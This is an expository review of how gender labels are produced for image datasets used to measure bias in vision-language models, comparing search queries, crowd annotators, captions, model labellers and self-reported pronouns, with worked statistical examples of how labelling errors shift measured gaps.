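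In another check, they kept only one picture in five, repeated this 500 times, and found that CLIP's accuracy and gaps barely changed. The results therefore do not depend on a few odd pictures in the set. But this check cannot show how the models would do on pictures further down the search rankings or on the missing occupations.

### Audits of search engines

In an audit of a search engine, by contrast, the query names an occupation but no gender, because the researcher wants to know whom the engine shows. Someone then has to assign a gender to each person in the results.

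Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013. Three paid online workers marked whether each picture showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender. The researchers used the majority answer and dropped pictures without one. They offered no non-binary option because they wanted to compare the results with US labour statistics, which count only men and women.

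Kay and colleagues also dropped more than half of the occupations, leaving 45. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines. Pictures of hairdressers often included the client, and the gender labels did not show which person was the hairdresser. The researchers considered asking the workers which person had the occupation, but feared that the answers would follow stereotypes. They excluded firefighters because only 64% of the pictures had a majority label. Many of the pictures showed dark silhouettes in uniform, and some workers labelled these "male" anyway.

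Unlike Hall and colleagues, they checked whether the filtering had distorted their choice of occupations. The mix of male-dominated and female-dominated work did not differ significantly between the 45 occupations and all 535 in the labour statistics. The check covers only the gender mix of workers in these occupations, not how web images depict them.

Kay and colleagues estimated that an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would have about 45% women in its image results, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 48%. Workers could produce the same shortfall by mislabelling women as men more often than the reverse. If they took one woman in ten for a man and never made the opposite mistake, an evenly split set of pictures would come out as 45% women. That error rate is implausibly high for clear photographs, but the silhouettes show that errors can favour "male". The study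 treated the majority label as correct, so its data cannot show how strongly errors favoured "male".

They also found that many of the pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly did not do the job, which is a problem for anyone who builds a benchmark from gendered searches. Across occupations, other online workers rated people of the minority gender as looking slightly less professional and less appropriate. The raters' prejudice and the pictures themselves may each explain part of this. If a set of "female construction workers" consists largely of women posing in costume, a vision-language model's failure to recognise the occupation may be a reasonable response to the pictures.

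#### A larger audit, with faces cut out

Guilbeault and colleagues built a far larger set in August 2020, collecting the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 categories of people, from "doctor" to "neighbour". They searched from new accounts so that browsing history could not affect the ranking, and obtained similar results from five other cities around the world. Software cropped each image closely around the face, and three online workers from a pool of 6,392 classified each face. Guilbeault and colleagues cite Kay and colleagues and a 2021 audit by Metaxa and colleagues as precedents for using three annotators.

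Cropping the images to the face removes one source of error, because annotators cannot use a stethoscope or a hard hat to guess gender. The main results held without the cropping too. Guilbeault and colleagues state that they measure the gender internet users perceive rather than how people identify, which suits an audit of what searchers see.

The workers could choose "non-binary" and chose it in 2% of judgements. The researchers left these answers out of the main analysis and collected more judgements until every face had three labels of "male" or "female". Guilbeault told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a study focused on men and women was "astronomically easier" to set up.

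All three workers agreed on 91% of images. The paper also reports a chance-corrected agreement score, Gwet's AC1, of 0.48. That level of unanimous agreement should give a score of about 0.88 if there are two equally common labels, so the two figures may describe different sets of judgements.

The audit scores each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.15 in Google's images and 0.08 in US census data, or 57.5% and 54% men. The measured bias depended partly on the labeller, since the shortage of women in the image results looked larger when an algorithm classified the faces than when people did.

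Guilbeault and colleagues then repeated the searches with a gender added, as in "female doctor", and collected another 491,169 images. Women were still underrepresented in the combined results, so either searches for women returned more men than searches for men returned women, or searches for women produced fewer usable faces. If the first explanation is right, query labels are less reliable for women than for men.

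#### Checking labels against known gender

In their methods, neither Kay and colleagues nor Guilbeault and colleagues describe comparing the workers' labels with the known gender of the people pictured. The 2024 audit comes closest, with 511,946 images of celebrities from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. The researchers describe the gender labels in this set as self-identified, but they used the set to repeat their main finding, not to test the workers. A simple test would be to mix some celebrity photographs into the workers' task and count the mismatches. This would not establish the error rate for ordinary people, whose photographs are less polished and whose faces are less familiar.

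A follow-up by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, used three kinds of gender label. Human coders labelled pictures from Google and from Wikipedia articles, algorithms labelled several older image sets, and public biographies supplied the gender of celebrities. Guilbeault and colleagues call the gender given in biographies the "true gender", although someone other than the celebrity may have written the biography. Women appeared younger than men with all three kinds of label. On IMDb, for example, female celebrities were 6.5 years younger on average. This agreement makes it unlikely that coders' mistakes about gender created the age gap, but it does not show how many individual labels were correct.

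The age gap also appeared in gendered searches, such as those for "female doctor" and "male doctor", although US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. The women in pictures collected this way therefore tend to look younger than the men. If a model is worse at recognising young-looking people as doctors, it will seem biased against women here even if it responds only to age. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the women and men on apparent age before comparing them.

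## What annotators, captions and models agree on

Labels from caption writers, annotators and models, unlike search queries, are responses to the picture itself, so researchers can compare these labels on the same images. When two sources both name a gender, they usually name the same one. They differ much more in how often they name a gender.

### Caption labels on COCO

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) used a narrower version of the rule that Wang and colleagues later applied to COCO's five captions per photograph. It looked only for the words "man" and "woman", labelled an image if either word appeared in any caption, and dropped images whose captions contained both.

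One caption writer's choice of words can decide an image's gender label. If four people describe a photograph as "a surfer on a wave" and the fifth writes "a man surfing", the image is labelled male. The other four may have been unable to tell the surfer's gender, or may not have thought it worth mentioning, and their captions don't show which.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, compared caption labels with direct judgements. They started with the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set and kept people whose bounding boxes covered at least 5,500 pixels, which left 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Three paid online workers labelled each person male, female or "unsure".

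Captions describe whole images, so the researchers gave each image one label, that of the largest person in the frame. If the second-largest person had the opposite label and was more than half as large, they labelled the image "both".

The caption rule labelled 5,413 images. The annotators' labels matched the rule's labels on 66.3% of them (about 3,590 images) and contradicted them on 1.4% (about 76). The remaining 32.3% (about 1,750) would be excluded under the annotations because they had no reliable single gender, for instance because the person was too small or the image showed people of different genders.

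When the annotators' labels and the caption rule both gave an image a single gender, they agreed about 98% of the time. Caption writers who use "man" or "woman" rarely disagree with annotators about how the person looks. The weakness of caption labels is that they miss many images. The caption rule correctly labelled only a third of the 10,780 images to which the annotators' labels gave a single gender.

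Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the rule by ignoring images without a large enough person, adding words such as "boy", "lady" and "gentlemen", and varying how many of the five captions had to mention a gender. These changes produced more correct labels and a higher accuracy, but every version remained inaccurate, incomplete or both. A stricter threshold removes any photograph that most writers described with a gender-neutral word like "skateboarder".

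The missing images may not be random. In the same captions, writers used a racial term for 0.54% of people who appear to be Black and 0.03% of people who appear to be white, which suggests that they mention a trait when it differs from what they see as normal. The study did not test whether they treat gender the same way. If they do, "woman" will appear more often in captions of female mechanics than "man" does in captions of male mechanics, and a set of mechanics labelled from captions would overrepresent women.

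Caption labels are also an awkward standard for evaluating captioning models trained on COCO, because those models learned from captions written under the same conditions. A high score partly reflects how well a model imitates COCO's writers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who commission captions could tell writers not to label gender. That would stop writers from guessing, but researchers could no longer take gender labels from the captions.

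### Three judgements of one person

The workers' majority label was "male" for 47.4% of the people in COCO, "female" for 23.7% and "unsure" for 26.6%. The workers reached no consensus on the remaining 2.2%, or about 620 people, including some whom one worker called male and another female.

Contradictory labels were most common for children, people whose facial features were obscured, and people whose features go against gender stereotypes. The researchers' example of the last group is a "woman with short hair". This description calls the person a woman, although the annotators disagreed about the person's gender and nobody had asked the person.

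Of the workers who stated their gender, 63.2% were men, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether men and women label differently. On their scale, disagreement averaged 0.109 between two workers of the same gender and 0.112 between two of different genders, so a more balanced workforce would probably have produced much the same labels. That result is reassuring for a study of perceived gender, although men and women who grew up with the same ideas about hair and clothes can be expected to agree.

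The quality checks also favoured agreement. Each batch of 50 images contained five test images from a pool of 57 that five people, including one of the researchers, had labelled identically. Only workers who labelled the test images correctly could submit the batch. The check excludes careless workers, but it would also exclude a careful worker who saw a person in a test image differently.

### How the wording of the question varies

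Researchers asked annotators about gender in different ways for three other image sets. Schumann and colleagues built MIAP by labelling everyone visible in 100,000 photographs from Google's Open Images collection. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) introduced PHASE, which labels people in Conceptual Captions, the collection of web pictures that Ross and colleagues had searched for men and women at work. Gustafson and colleagues built FACET, which covers people in 52 categories, mostly occupations, sports and hobbies.

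| | COCO (2021 labels) | MIAP | PHASE | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled | 28,315 | 454,331 | 35,347 | 49,551 |
| Gender options | Male; female | Predominantly feminine; predominantly masculine | Man; woman | More stereotypically female attributes; more stereotypically male attributes; outside the gender binary |
| Option for unclear cases | Unsure | Unknown | Unsure | Cannot be determined |
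| People who ended up with that label | 26.6% | 39.5% | 0.8% | 11% |
| Gender judgements per person | 3 | Not reported | 3 | 1 |

According to MIAP's guidelines, norms of gender expression vary between cultures and over time, and no single feature is enough to determine a person's gender expression. Annotators were to "consider the entirety of a person's appearance", and the example pictures included women with short hair. They were to choose "unknown" when the image held too little information, but they could name a gender for someone whose face was hidden. Schumann and colleagues left out a non-binary option on the grounds that nobody can label gender identity from an image.

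The published version of MIAP also lists the gender of everyone labelled "young" as "unknown", as a precaution against misuse. "Unknown" can therefore mean either that the annotators could not tell or that the researchers withheld the answer. Anyone who treats it as a sign of an ambiguous appearance will wrongly include many children whose gender the annotators had labelled without difficulty.

PHASE had no non-binary option for labelling people in images either. Garcia and colleagues offered "nonbinary" and "others" when they asked the 84 workers about their own gender, but all of them answered "man" or "woman". When workers labelled the gender of a person in an image, they saw only a crop of that person, so that they could not rely on the rest of the scene. Annotators in the COCO study saw the whole photograph, with a box around the person.

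FACET's annotators placed 95 people, 0.2% of the total, outside the gender binary, but it is hard to say what this figure measures. Annotators first labelled practice images, and only those whose answers were close enough to the researchers' own went on to the real task. Gustafson and colleagues describe this as a way to keep out people with a consistent bias, but it also means that the annotators had learned how the researchers distinguished "male", "female" and neither.

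The share of unclear labels ranges from under 1% to almost 40%, and wording is unlikely to explain all of that range. MIAP includes small figures in the background. PHASE and the COCO study used similar minimum sizes (5,000 and 5,500 pixels) and the same word, "unsure", yet the COCO share is more than 30 times as high. The photographs probably account for much of the difference. The most common activity in PHASE was posing (28.6% of people), while COCO shows everyday scenes. Garcia and colleagues also removed crops from PHASE if they showed several people or were not photographs. But COCO's instructions told workers to choose "unsure" if the person was small or unclear, which may have encouraged them to use it. No study gave annotators the same photographs under both sets of instructions, so the effect of the wording remains unknown.

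### What kappa adds to a percentage

In PHASE, all three workers gave the same gender label to 92.5% of people. A raw percentage like this is hard to interpret, because annotators who label at random also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. In the invented example below, two annotators label 100 street photographs and 100 photographs from building sites.

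| First annotator, second annotator | Street | Building sites |
|---|---|---|
| Man, man | 60 | 90 |
| Woman, woman | 30 | 0 |
| Man, woman | 5 | 5 |
| Woman, man | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | −0.05 |

On the street photographs, each annotator says "man" 65% of the time and "woman" 35% of the time. Two people giving those answers at random would both say "man" 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of the time and both say "woman" 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the time, so they would agree on 54.5% of photographs by chance. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.78.

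The annotators again agree on 90 of the 100 building-site photographs, but they never agree that anyone is a woman. Each says "man" 95% of the time, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa falls just below zero. A bias study of occupations dominated by one gender can therefore report high agreement even when its labels for the rarer gender are unreliable.

PHASE does not have this problem. Garcia and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. This version of kappa is for three or more annotators and compares them in pairs. All three workers agree in 92.5% of cases, so every pair matches. In another 7.1%, two of the three agree, so one pair in three matches. The average agreement between pairs is therefore 0.925 + 0.071 / 3 = 0.949. Workers answered "man" 63.3% of the time, "woman" 34.8% and "unsure" 1.9%, so the agreement expected by chance is about 0.522. Kappa is then (0.949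 − 0.522) / (1 − 0.522), or 0.89.

That is much higher than for the other traits the same set covers. Kappa was 0.44 for age, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.59 for skin tone, which had only two categories, lighter and darker. People largely look for the same things when they judge gender in such pictures.

Kappa measures agreement across the whole set, so it doesn't show which people annotators disagreed on, and researchers handle those people differently. If two workers say "man" and one says "woman", PHASE's combined label is "man", while under the rule for COCO the same answers count as no consensus. In PHASE's training images, annotators split two to one on 7.1% of people, or almost 1,900. The combined labels for these people look the same as unanimous ones, but Garcia and colleagues also publish the separate judgements, so other researchers can find the split cases.

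Nobody can calculate a kappa for gender in FACET, because Gustafson and colleagues collected only one judgement of gender per person. They collected three judgements only for skin tone, which they expected to be subjective, because they wanted to record the spread of opinion. If an annotator made a mistake about someone's gender, that mistake became the label.

### Models as annotators

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models instead. Many first compare the model's labels with those of human annotators. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* reports high agreement between models and annotators on 5,000 images, including some from MIAP and PHASE.

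The choice of images favoured agreement. The researchers excluded children and teenagers, who are among the people about whom COCO's annotators most often contradicted one another. They took the highest-resolution crops from MIAP and PHASE, and split the images evenly between those labelled male and those labelled female, with none labelled "unknown". The result shows that models agree with annotators about clearly visible adults whom the annotators had labelled male or female.

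Girrbach and colleagues worked with much worse pictures when they labelled people in LAION-400M, a web collection. A detection program found about 277 million people in it. The researchers discarded anyone less than 30 pixels wide or high, because below that size automatic labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones (kappa fell below 0.8 and accuracy below 90%). This left roughly 200 million people.

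The classifier was trained on 100,000 images from a sample of 3 million, with 25,000 each labelled female, male, mixed and unclear. Three models had to agree on each label, except for about a quarter of the "mixed" images, where agreement between two was enough. The classifier matched the models' labels on 97.2% of the images held back for testing. Those images came from the same selection, so the figure is weak evidence of how the classifier performs on images where the three models disagree.

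Comparisons with human labels are more informative. The classifier matched PHASE's labels on 95% of images and FACET's on 90%. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that mistakes in FACET's labels could explain the lower figure. This is plausible because only one annotator assigned each label, but FACET's images may also be harder to classify. Having several annotators relabel the disputed images would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

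The researchers also asked two people to label 648 images from LAION-400M. The classifier never labelled someone male when the annotators had labelled them female, or the reverse. But an error that affects one person in a thousand would have about a 50% chance of not appearing in a sample of this size, and it would affect 200,000 people in the full set.

In unclear cases, the classifier sometimes output "male" or "female" where the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed". Girrbach and colleagues looked at these images and found that the classifier sometimes relied on cues such as clothing even though most of the person was hidden. As a result, their data set gives a gender label to some people whom human annotators would have left without one.

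### Missing labels

A model can also fail to give a label. It may refuse to discuss a person's gender, write "person", or give an answer that fits none of the options. If it does this more often for one group than for another, the remaining labels misrepresent the full set of images, even if they all match the annotators' labels.

In a hypothetical test, a model labels the gender of people in 100 photographs of women and 100 of men. It declines to answer for 30 of the women and 10 of the men, and correctly labels 63 of the remaining 70 women and 81 of the remaining 90 men. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups if only its answers count, but 63% for women and 81% for men across all the photographs. The model labels 45% of the people it answers for as women (72 of 160), although the full set is evenly split.

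Studies that keep only usable answers can't measure agreement on the images they leave out. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, one model screened 204,671 images for signs of a person's job. The researchers compared its decisions with those of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, on 5,971 images for which GPT-4V had answered "yes" or "no", and found a kappa of 0.72. That figure excludes images on which GPT-4V gave neither answer. The question was about jobs, but a comparison of gender labels that left out such images would have the same limitation.

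Forcing models to name a gender creates a different distortion. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that models which avoided gender when describing obscured workers mostly said "male" when they had to choose. A researcher who bans refusals may therefore get too many "male" labels instead of missing ones. It is safer to allow refusals, count them separately for each group that human annotators have labelled, and report accuracy with and without them.

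The older labels of Open Images, which Schumann and colleagues examined when they built MIAP, provide stronger evidence of uneven gaps. A classifier first proposed labels such as "person", "woman" or "suit" for each photograph, and annotators accepted or rejected each one. For the training images, annotators then drew boxes only for the most specific labels. In one photograph of a woman and several men in suits, the classifier had proposed "woman" but not "man", so the men got no box. In another photograph, it had proposed "girl" but not "woman". Annotators did not consider the person a girl, so she got no box either.

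When new annotators boxed everyone in 70,000 of the training images, the number of people labelled feminine rose by 22% and the number labelled masculine by 11%. Some of the newly labelled people may already have had a box marked only "person", but women seem to have been left out more often than men. Schumann and colleagues suspect that the looser everyday use of "girl" for adults is part of the reason. The original annotators had followed their instructions, and the gap arose because they could only respond to what the classifier proposed.

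Human gender labels can also be missing more often for some categories of people than for others. In FACET, about 24% of firefighters and 22% of doctors have no gender label, compared with 6% of guitarists and 4% of singers. Helmets and surgical masks are the likely cause, and Gustafson and colleagues note that many of the medical pictures date from the Covid-19 pandemic. A gender gap calculated for FACET's doctors therefore leaves out more than a fifth of them, probably those whose faces are hardest to see.

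### Why models confirm human labels

Models' agreement with annotators is less independent than it looks, because vision-language models learn what "woman" looks like from pictures that people have described as showing women. If people tend to write "man" about anyone with short hair and work clothes, a model trained on their descriptions will learn to do the same. Annotators who share the habit will then confirm the model's labels.

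The labels for LAION-400M add more steps of this kind. Suppose a web photograph shows a woman with short hair wearing overalls. Three models that learned from similar descriptions all label her "male". Because they agree, the photograph is added to the training set, and the new classifier learns to label people like her as male. Human annotators then check a sample and find nothing wrong, because they would also have labelled her "man".

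Using three models protects less against such errors than it seems to. If each model mislabelled 10% of women and the mistakes were independent, all three would mislabel only one woman in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with one in ten if they all made the same mistakes. The models used for LAION-400M come from different developers, but all were trained on large collections of pictures with text, so their mistakes probably overlap a good deal.

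Model labels are still suitable for estimating perceived gender, because a model that has learned observers' habits can predict what a typical observer would say. The 95% agreement with PHASE is good evidence that this works on similar pictures. The circularity matters when researchers use the labels to test another model for the same habits, because the test will count mistakes that both models make as correct answers.

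High agreement shows that a label is reliable, but kappa doesn't take into account how the person in the picture would answer. In PHASE, kappa would be 0.89 whether one person in a hundred or one in ten would reject a label that all three workers had given them. This matters especially if a study presents the labels as people's actual gender.

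## Image sets in which people state their own gender or pronouns

To get a self-reported label, a researcher must either ask the person in the photograph or find something they have already written about themselves. The few image sets with such labels differ greatly in how the labels were collected.

### An early claim of self-identification

Srinivasan and Bisk's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2021) tested VL-BERT, a model that guesses a hidden word in a caption from the other words and a photograph. They chose three pairs of objects with opposite stereotypes: purse and briefcase, apron and suit, wine and beer. For each object they collected 12 photographs, six of men and six of women, and gave the model captions such as "The person is carrying a ___". The score that links purses to pictures of women is

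S(purse, women) = ln(average probability of "purse" with the six photographs of women / probability of "purse" with no photograph).

The bias is the score for women minus the equivalent score for men. The model was more confident about purses and aprons when the photograph showed a woman, and about briefcases and beer when it showed a man. The person's gender made little difference for suits and wine.

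Srinivasan and Bisk say that the people in the photographs identified themselves as male or female, but not who recorded their answers or what the question was. The appendix shows all 72 photographs without naming a source. In a footnote, Srinivasan and Bisk add that "male" and "female" refer to gender presentation in this study, so a reader can't tell whether the labels record what the people said or how they looked.

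With six pictures per group, a single wrong label can noticeably change the measured bias. Suppose the model gives "purse" a probability of 0.6 for every photograph of a woman and 0.2 for every photograph of a man. The bias is ln(0.6 / 0.2), or 1.10. If one of the six photographs labelled as women shows a man, the average for that group falls to 0.53 and the measured bias to 0.98.

### Hashtags as self-description

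In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) looked for statements that people had already published about their own gender. The researchers asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances for words that people use to describe their gender and received 24. From these they chose seven Instagram hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They downloaded recent public posts and kept 350 photographs for each hashtag, 2,450 in all. Each photograph had to show one clear face, at least three-quarters visible and without a distorting filter.

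The researchers ran the photographs through commercial image-analysis services from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Google's service did not classify gender, and the other four had only two gender categories. Those four were consistently less accurate for trans people than for others. *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex not gender identity*, a College Fix news report on the study, reports an average accuracy of 98% for cisgender (non-trans) men and women and an error rate of roughly 30% for trans men.

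For the three hashtags outside the binary, the error rate was 100%, as Keyes had argued it must be for any system with two outputs. These hashtags accounted for 1,050 of the 2,450 photographs, so even a classifier that labelled every man and woman correctly would have scored only 57% on the whole set. The services' confidence scores do not reveal this problem. Clarifai once rated a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 likely to be female and 0.49997 likely to be male, almost the maximum uncertainty possible with two labels.

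The same companies' image-labelling services, which attach free-form words to a picture, were less consistent. A single photograph could receive "boy", "daughter" and "son" together. These results are historical, since all the services date from 2019, but a model restricted to "his" or "her" still has the same limit, because it cannot be correct for people who use neither pronoun.

University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) describes each photograph as labelled by its owner. Account owners know more about their own gender than a search engine does, but hashtags are also search terms that people add so others will find a post, and the face in the post may be a friend's. Many posts carried two or more of the seven hashtags, so the groups overlap. Describing the people in #woman posts as "cisgender" is also an inference, because a trans woman can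 use that hashtag.

The method finds only people who choose to label themselves, so a trans man who never mentions being trans in public will not appear under #transman. If such men are more often taken for cisgender men on sight, the 30% error rate overstates the rate for trans men in general. Researchers can't check this from the photographs, because they don't know who is missing.

### Asking the people in the pictures

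Participants in Meta's Casual Conversations (2021) and its successor (2023) stated their own age and gender. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version as 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities. The second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries, who also gave their language, location and any disability. Annotators labelled skin tone in both versions, and features such as voice timbre in the second.

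In the second version, the people in the videos mostly sit indoors, facing the camera, with only their head and shoulders in view. A researcher can check which pronoun a model uses for them, but it is much harder to check whether the model mistakes a female doctor for a nurse, because the videos show little of what anybody does.

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues built FHIBE at Sony AI partly to fill this gap. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries or areas. Most of the people submitted photographs of themselves, often old ones, and some appear beside the person who submitted the photograph. About 45% of the photographs come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, regions that are underrepresented in web collections. The researchers put Africa's share of COCO at 3%.

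Everyone in the pictures answered a question about their pronouns. The options were "she/her/hers", "he/him/his", "they/them/theirs", "ze/zir/zirs", "none of the above" and "prefer not to say", and people could choose more than one of the first four. Participants reported their details as they were when the photograph was taken, so someone whose pronouns have changed since 2012 can submit a picture from that year with the pronouns they used then.

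#### Why pronouns

The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* explains why people were asked for their pronouns instead of their gender identity or sex assigned at birth. Because the set is public, answers such as "transgender woman" or "intersex" could put people at risk. Pronouns reveal less and are more likely to be public already. In response to the objection that pronouns do not correspond to anything visible, the supplement argues that gender and sex cannot be reliably judged from appearance either.

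A person's pronouns do not establish their gender, since a woman and a non-binary person may both use "she". If a model writes "she is cooking" about either of them, the pronoun label shows that the model was correct, but it is not enough to tell whether "a woman is cooking" would also be correct. FHIBE is therefore better evidence about pronouns than about gendered nouns, although both are common in captions.

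In the data set's documentation, Hutiri and Hoag list gender identity and biological sex among the things people reported, which conflicts with the paper. Their more detailed table of questions includes only pronouns, so the list is probably a mistake.

#### What it cost

The Sony team bought 28,703 photographs from three companies for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. They discarded 6,868 for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 per photograph kept, excluding the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. GeoDE, a set of 61,940 photographs of objects, cost $1.08 per image, also excluding researchers' time.

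Payment also attracted fraud. The median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage, and some people apparently sent in photographs of strangers. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then randomly sampled 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, searched the web by hand and found pictures of 14 of them, or 3.5%. They removed those 14 but did not search as thoroughly for everyone else. If the rate is the same among the others, a similar search would find pictures of about 55 of them.

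Some of those people may have submitted their own published photographs. If they did not, a stranger guessed the "self-reported" pronoun from a picture, so it records perceived gender. The number is small, but such errors will make self-report and appearance seem to agree slightly more than they do.

### CLIP and BLIP-2 against stated pronouns

Xiang, Andrews and colleagues used FHIBE to test two vision-language models. For CLIP, they wrote 16 short descriptions, with four each for a female, a male and a gender-neutral person, and four that left gender out, such as "A photo of a person." CLIP's best match was a description that left gender out for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she". The researchers conclude that the model treats men as the default person.

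CLIP's mistakes depended heavily on people's hair. Error rates were lowest for conventional combinations of pronoun and hair, such as "he" with short hair or none, and the model often misgendered people who use "he" and have long hair.

These results are harder to interpret because the people in the photographs had stated their pronouns, but the descriptions refer to a "female person" or to "female visual features". One of the gender-neutral descriptions mentions "non-binary visual features", which implies that there is a standard non-binary appearance. The test therefore measures how well the appearance CLIP associates with being male or female predicts a person's pronouns.

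The researchers asked BLIP-2 "Why is this person likable?" and used a program to pick out the pronoun in the reply. The error rate was five times as high for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". Some replies gave gender as the reason, as in "because she is a woman".

The researchers also asked about the person's job, and the replies included "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief" for particular groups. BLIP-2 answered the question about likability for 93% of photographs but the question about jobs for only 63%. The findings on jobs therefore leave out more than a third of the photographs, and the missing replies may not be spread evenly across the groups.

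CLIP also misgendered people who use "she" more often than people who use "he". In VisoGender's photographs of one person at work, where the labels come from appearance, it had been 14 points more accurate for women. The two tests also used different people, settings and wording, so comparing them doesn't show that self-report exposed a hidden bias. Both models were more than two years old when FHIBE appeared in November 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

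### The same detectors on five image sets

Simpler software, which only has to find people or faces in a picture, allows a cleaner comparison. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports how the same programs perform on FHIBE and on older sets with labels of perceived gender, including WIDER FACE, a collection for testing face detection. The score is recall, the share of people or faces that the program finds, averaged over looser and stricter definitions of a match. The table gives the score for women (or "she") minus the score for men (or "he"), in percentage points.

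| Image set | Source of label | DETR (people) | Faster R-CNN (people) | MTCNN (faces) | RetinaFace (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Annotators | −2 | −3 | +3 | +1 |
| MIAP | Annotators | +6 | +2 | – | – |
| FACET | Annotators | 0 | −2 | – | – |
| WIDER FACE | Annotators | – | – | +8 | +5 |
| FHIBE | Stated pronouns | −2 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

FHIBE's results fall within the range of the others and are close to COCO's. For DETR, the three sets with annotators' labels differ by up to eight points. The kind of photograph probably affects these gaps more than the kind of label does, as we would expect if annotators' labels match self-reports for most people.

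Xiang, Andrews and colleagues also traced part of the difference in face detection between pronoun groups to people's appearance. RetinaFace more easily detected the faces of people who use "she", and a lack of visible hair explained part of this difference. People with no visible hair who use "he" were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect, while those who use "she" usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

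### How wrong labels change a measured gap

Even if annotators label most people's gender correctly, how much their mistakes matter depends on which people they mislabel.

Suppose a study wants to know how much better a model does on men than on women. Let p_M and p_W be the model's true accuracy on each, and let

- a be the share of people labelled "woman" who are men, and
- b be the share of people labelled "man" who are women.

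The group labelled "woman" is a mixture, and so is the group labelled "man". If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with how well the model handles a person, the measured accuracies are

- group labelled "woman": (1 − a) p_W + a p_M
- group labelled "man": (1 − b) p_M + b p_W

Subtracting the first from the second gives

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × (p_M − p_W).

With a = b = 0.05, the measured gap is 0.9 times the true gap, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 18. Such mistakes make a model look fairer than it is. A researcher who knew a and b could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.9.

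Both shares are measured within the labelled groups, so they can differ greatly from the annotators' error rate when one gender is rare. If annotators misread 5% of each gender in a set of 900 male and 100 female firefighters, they label 45 men as women and 5 women as men. The group labelled "woman" then has 95 women and 45 men, so men make up 32% of it (a), while women make up only 0.6% of the group labelled "man" (b). The measured gap shrinks to about two-thirds of the true one, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 13.5. Annotators who are 95% accurate can therefore produce poor labels for occupations where one gender is rare, which are the ones that interest bias researchers.

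#### When the mistakes are not random

The formula fails if the people whom annotators misread are unusually hard or easy for the model. In an invented test, a model has to name the occupations of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. It answers correctly for 800 of the women and 900 of the men, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. Annotators misread 50 women and 50 men, so a and b are both 0.05.

| The model's answers for the 100 misread people | Accuracy, labelled "woman" | Accuracy, labelled "man" | Measured gap |
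|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as for others of their gender | 80.5% | 89.5% | 9 points |
| Wrong for all the women, as usual for the men | 84.5% | 85.5% | 1 point |
| Wrong for all 100 | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Right for all the women, wrong for all the men | 75% | 95% | 20 points |

In the second row, as with the invented engineers, errors on women mislabelled as men are counted in the men's group. The gap nearly vanishes, and dividing it by 0.9 restores almost none of the true gap. In the last row, the same number of labelling mistakes doubles the gap. A study therefore can't show that wrong labels are harmless by reporting only their proportion.

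Annotators' mistakes affect tests of pronouns more. As in the earlier example of misgendering, a model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators gets a perfect score against their labels, and this can also hide a gap between men and women. If annotators and the model both misread 5% of women but only 1% of men, the labels hide a gap of four percentage points. The difference that Xiang, Andrews and colleagues found in BLIP-2's errors could disappear if annotators make the same mistakes as the model.

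Some evidence suggests that CLIP and human annotators misjudge the gender of similar people. CLIP was wrong most often about people with unconventional hair, and COCO's annotators disagreed with one another most often about groups that included people whose features went against gender stereotypes. These findings come from different photographs, so they don't show how far the two kinds of mistake overlap.

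### Annotators against self-report

To find a and b, a researcher would ask annotators to label the gender of people who have stated their own, without showing the annotators those statements. None of the projects in this section reports such a test. Scheuerman and colleagues compared software's output with hashtags, and the Sony team compared models' output with pronouns. According to the Sony team, the annotators for Casual Conversations labelled skin tone, while participants stated their own gender.

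In FHIBE, workers who checked the photographs could add a second opinion when they disagreed with a participant's account of their own visible hair or eye colour, and the data set includes both answers. The team told the workers not to check pronouns, on the grounds that pronouns can't be seen. This decision respects the participants, but it also means that FHIBE doesn't record any disagreements about gender.

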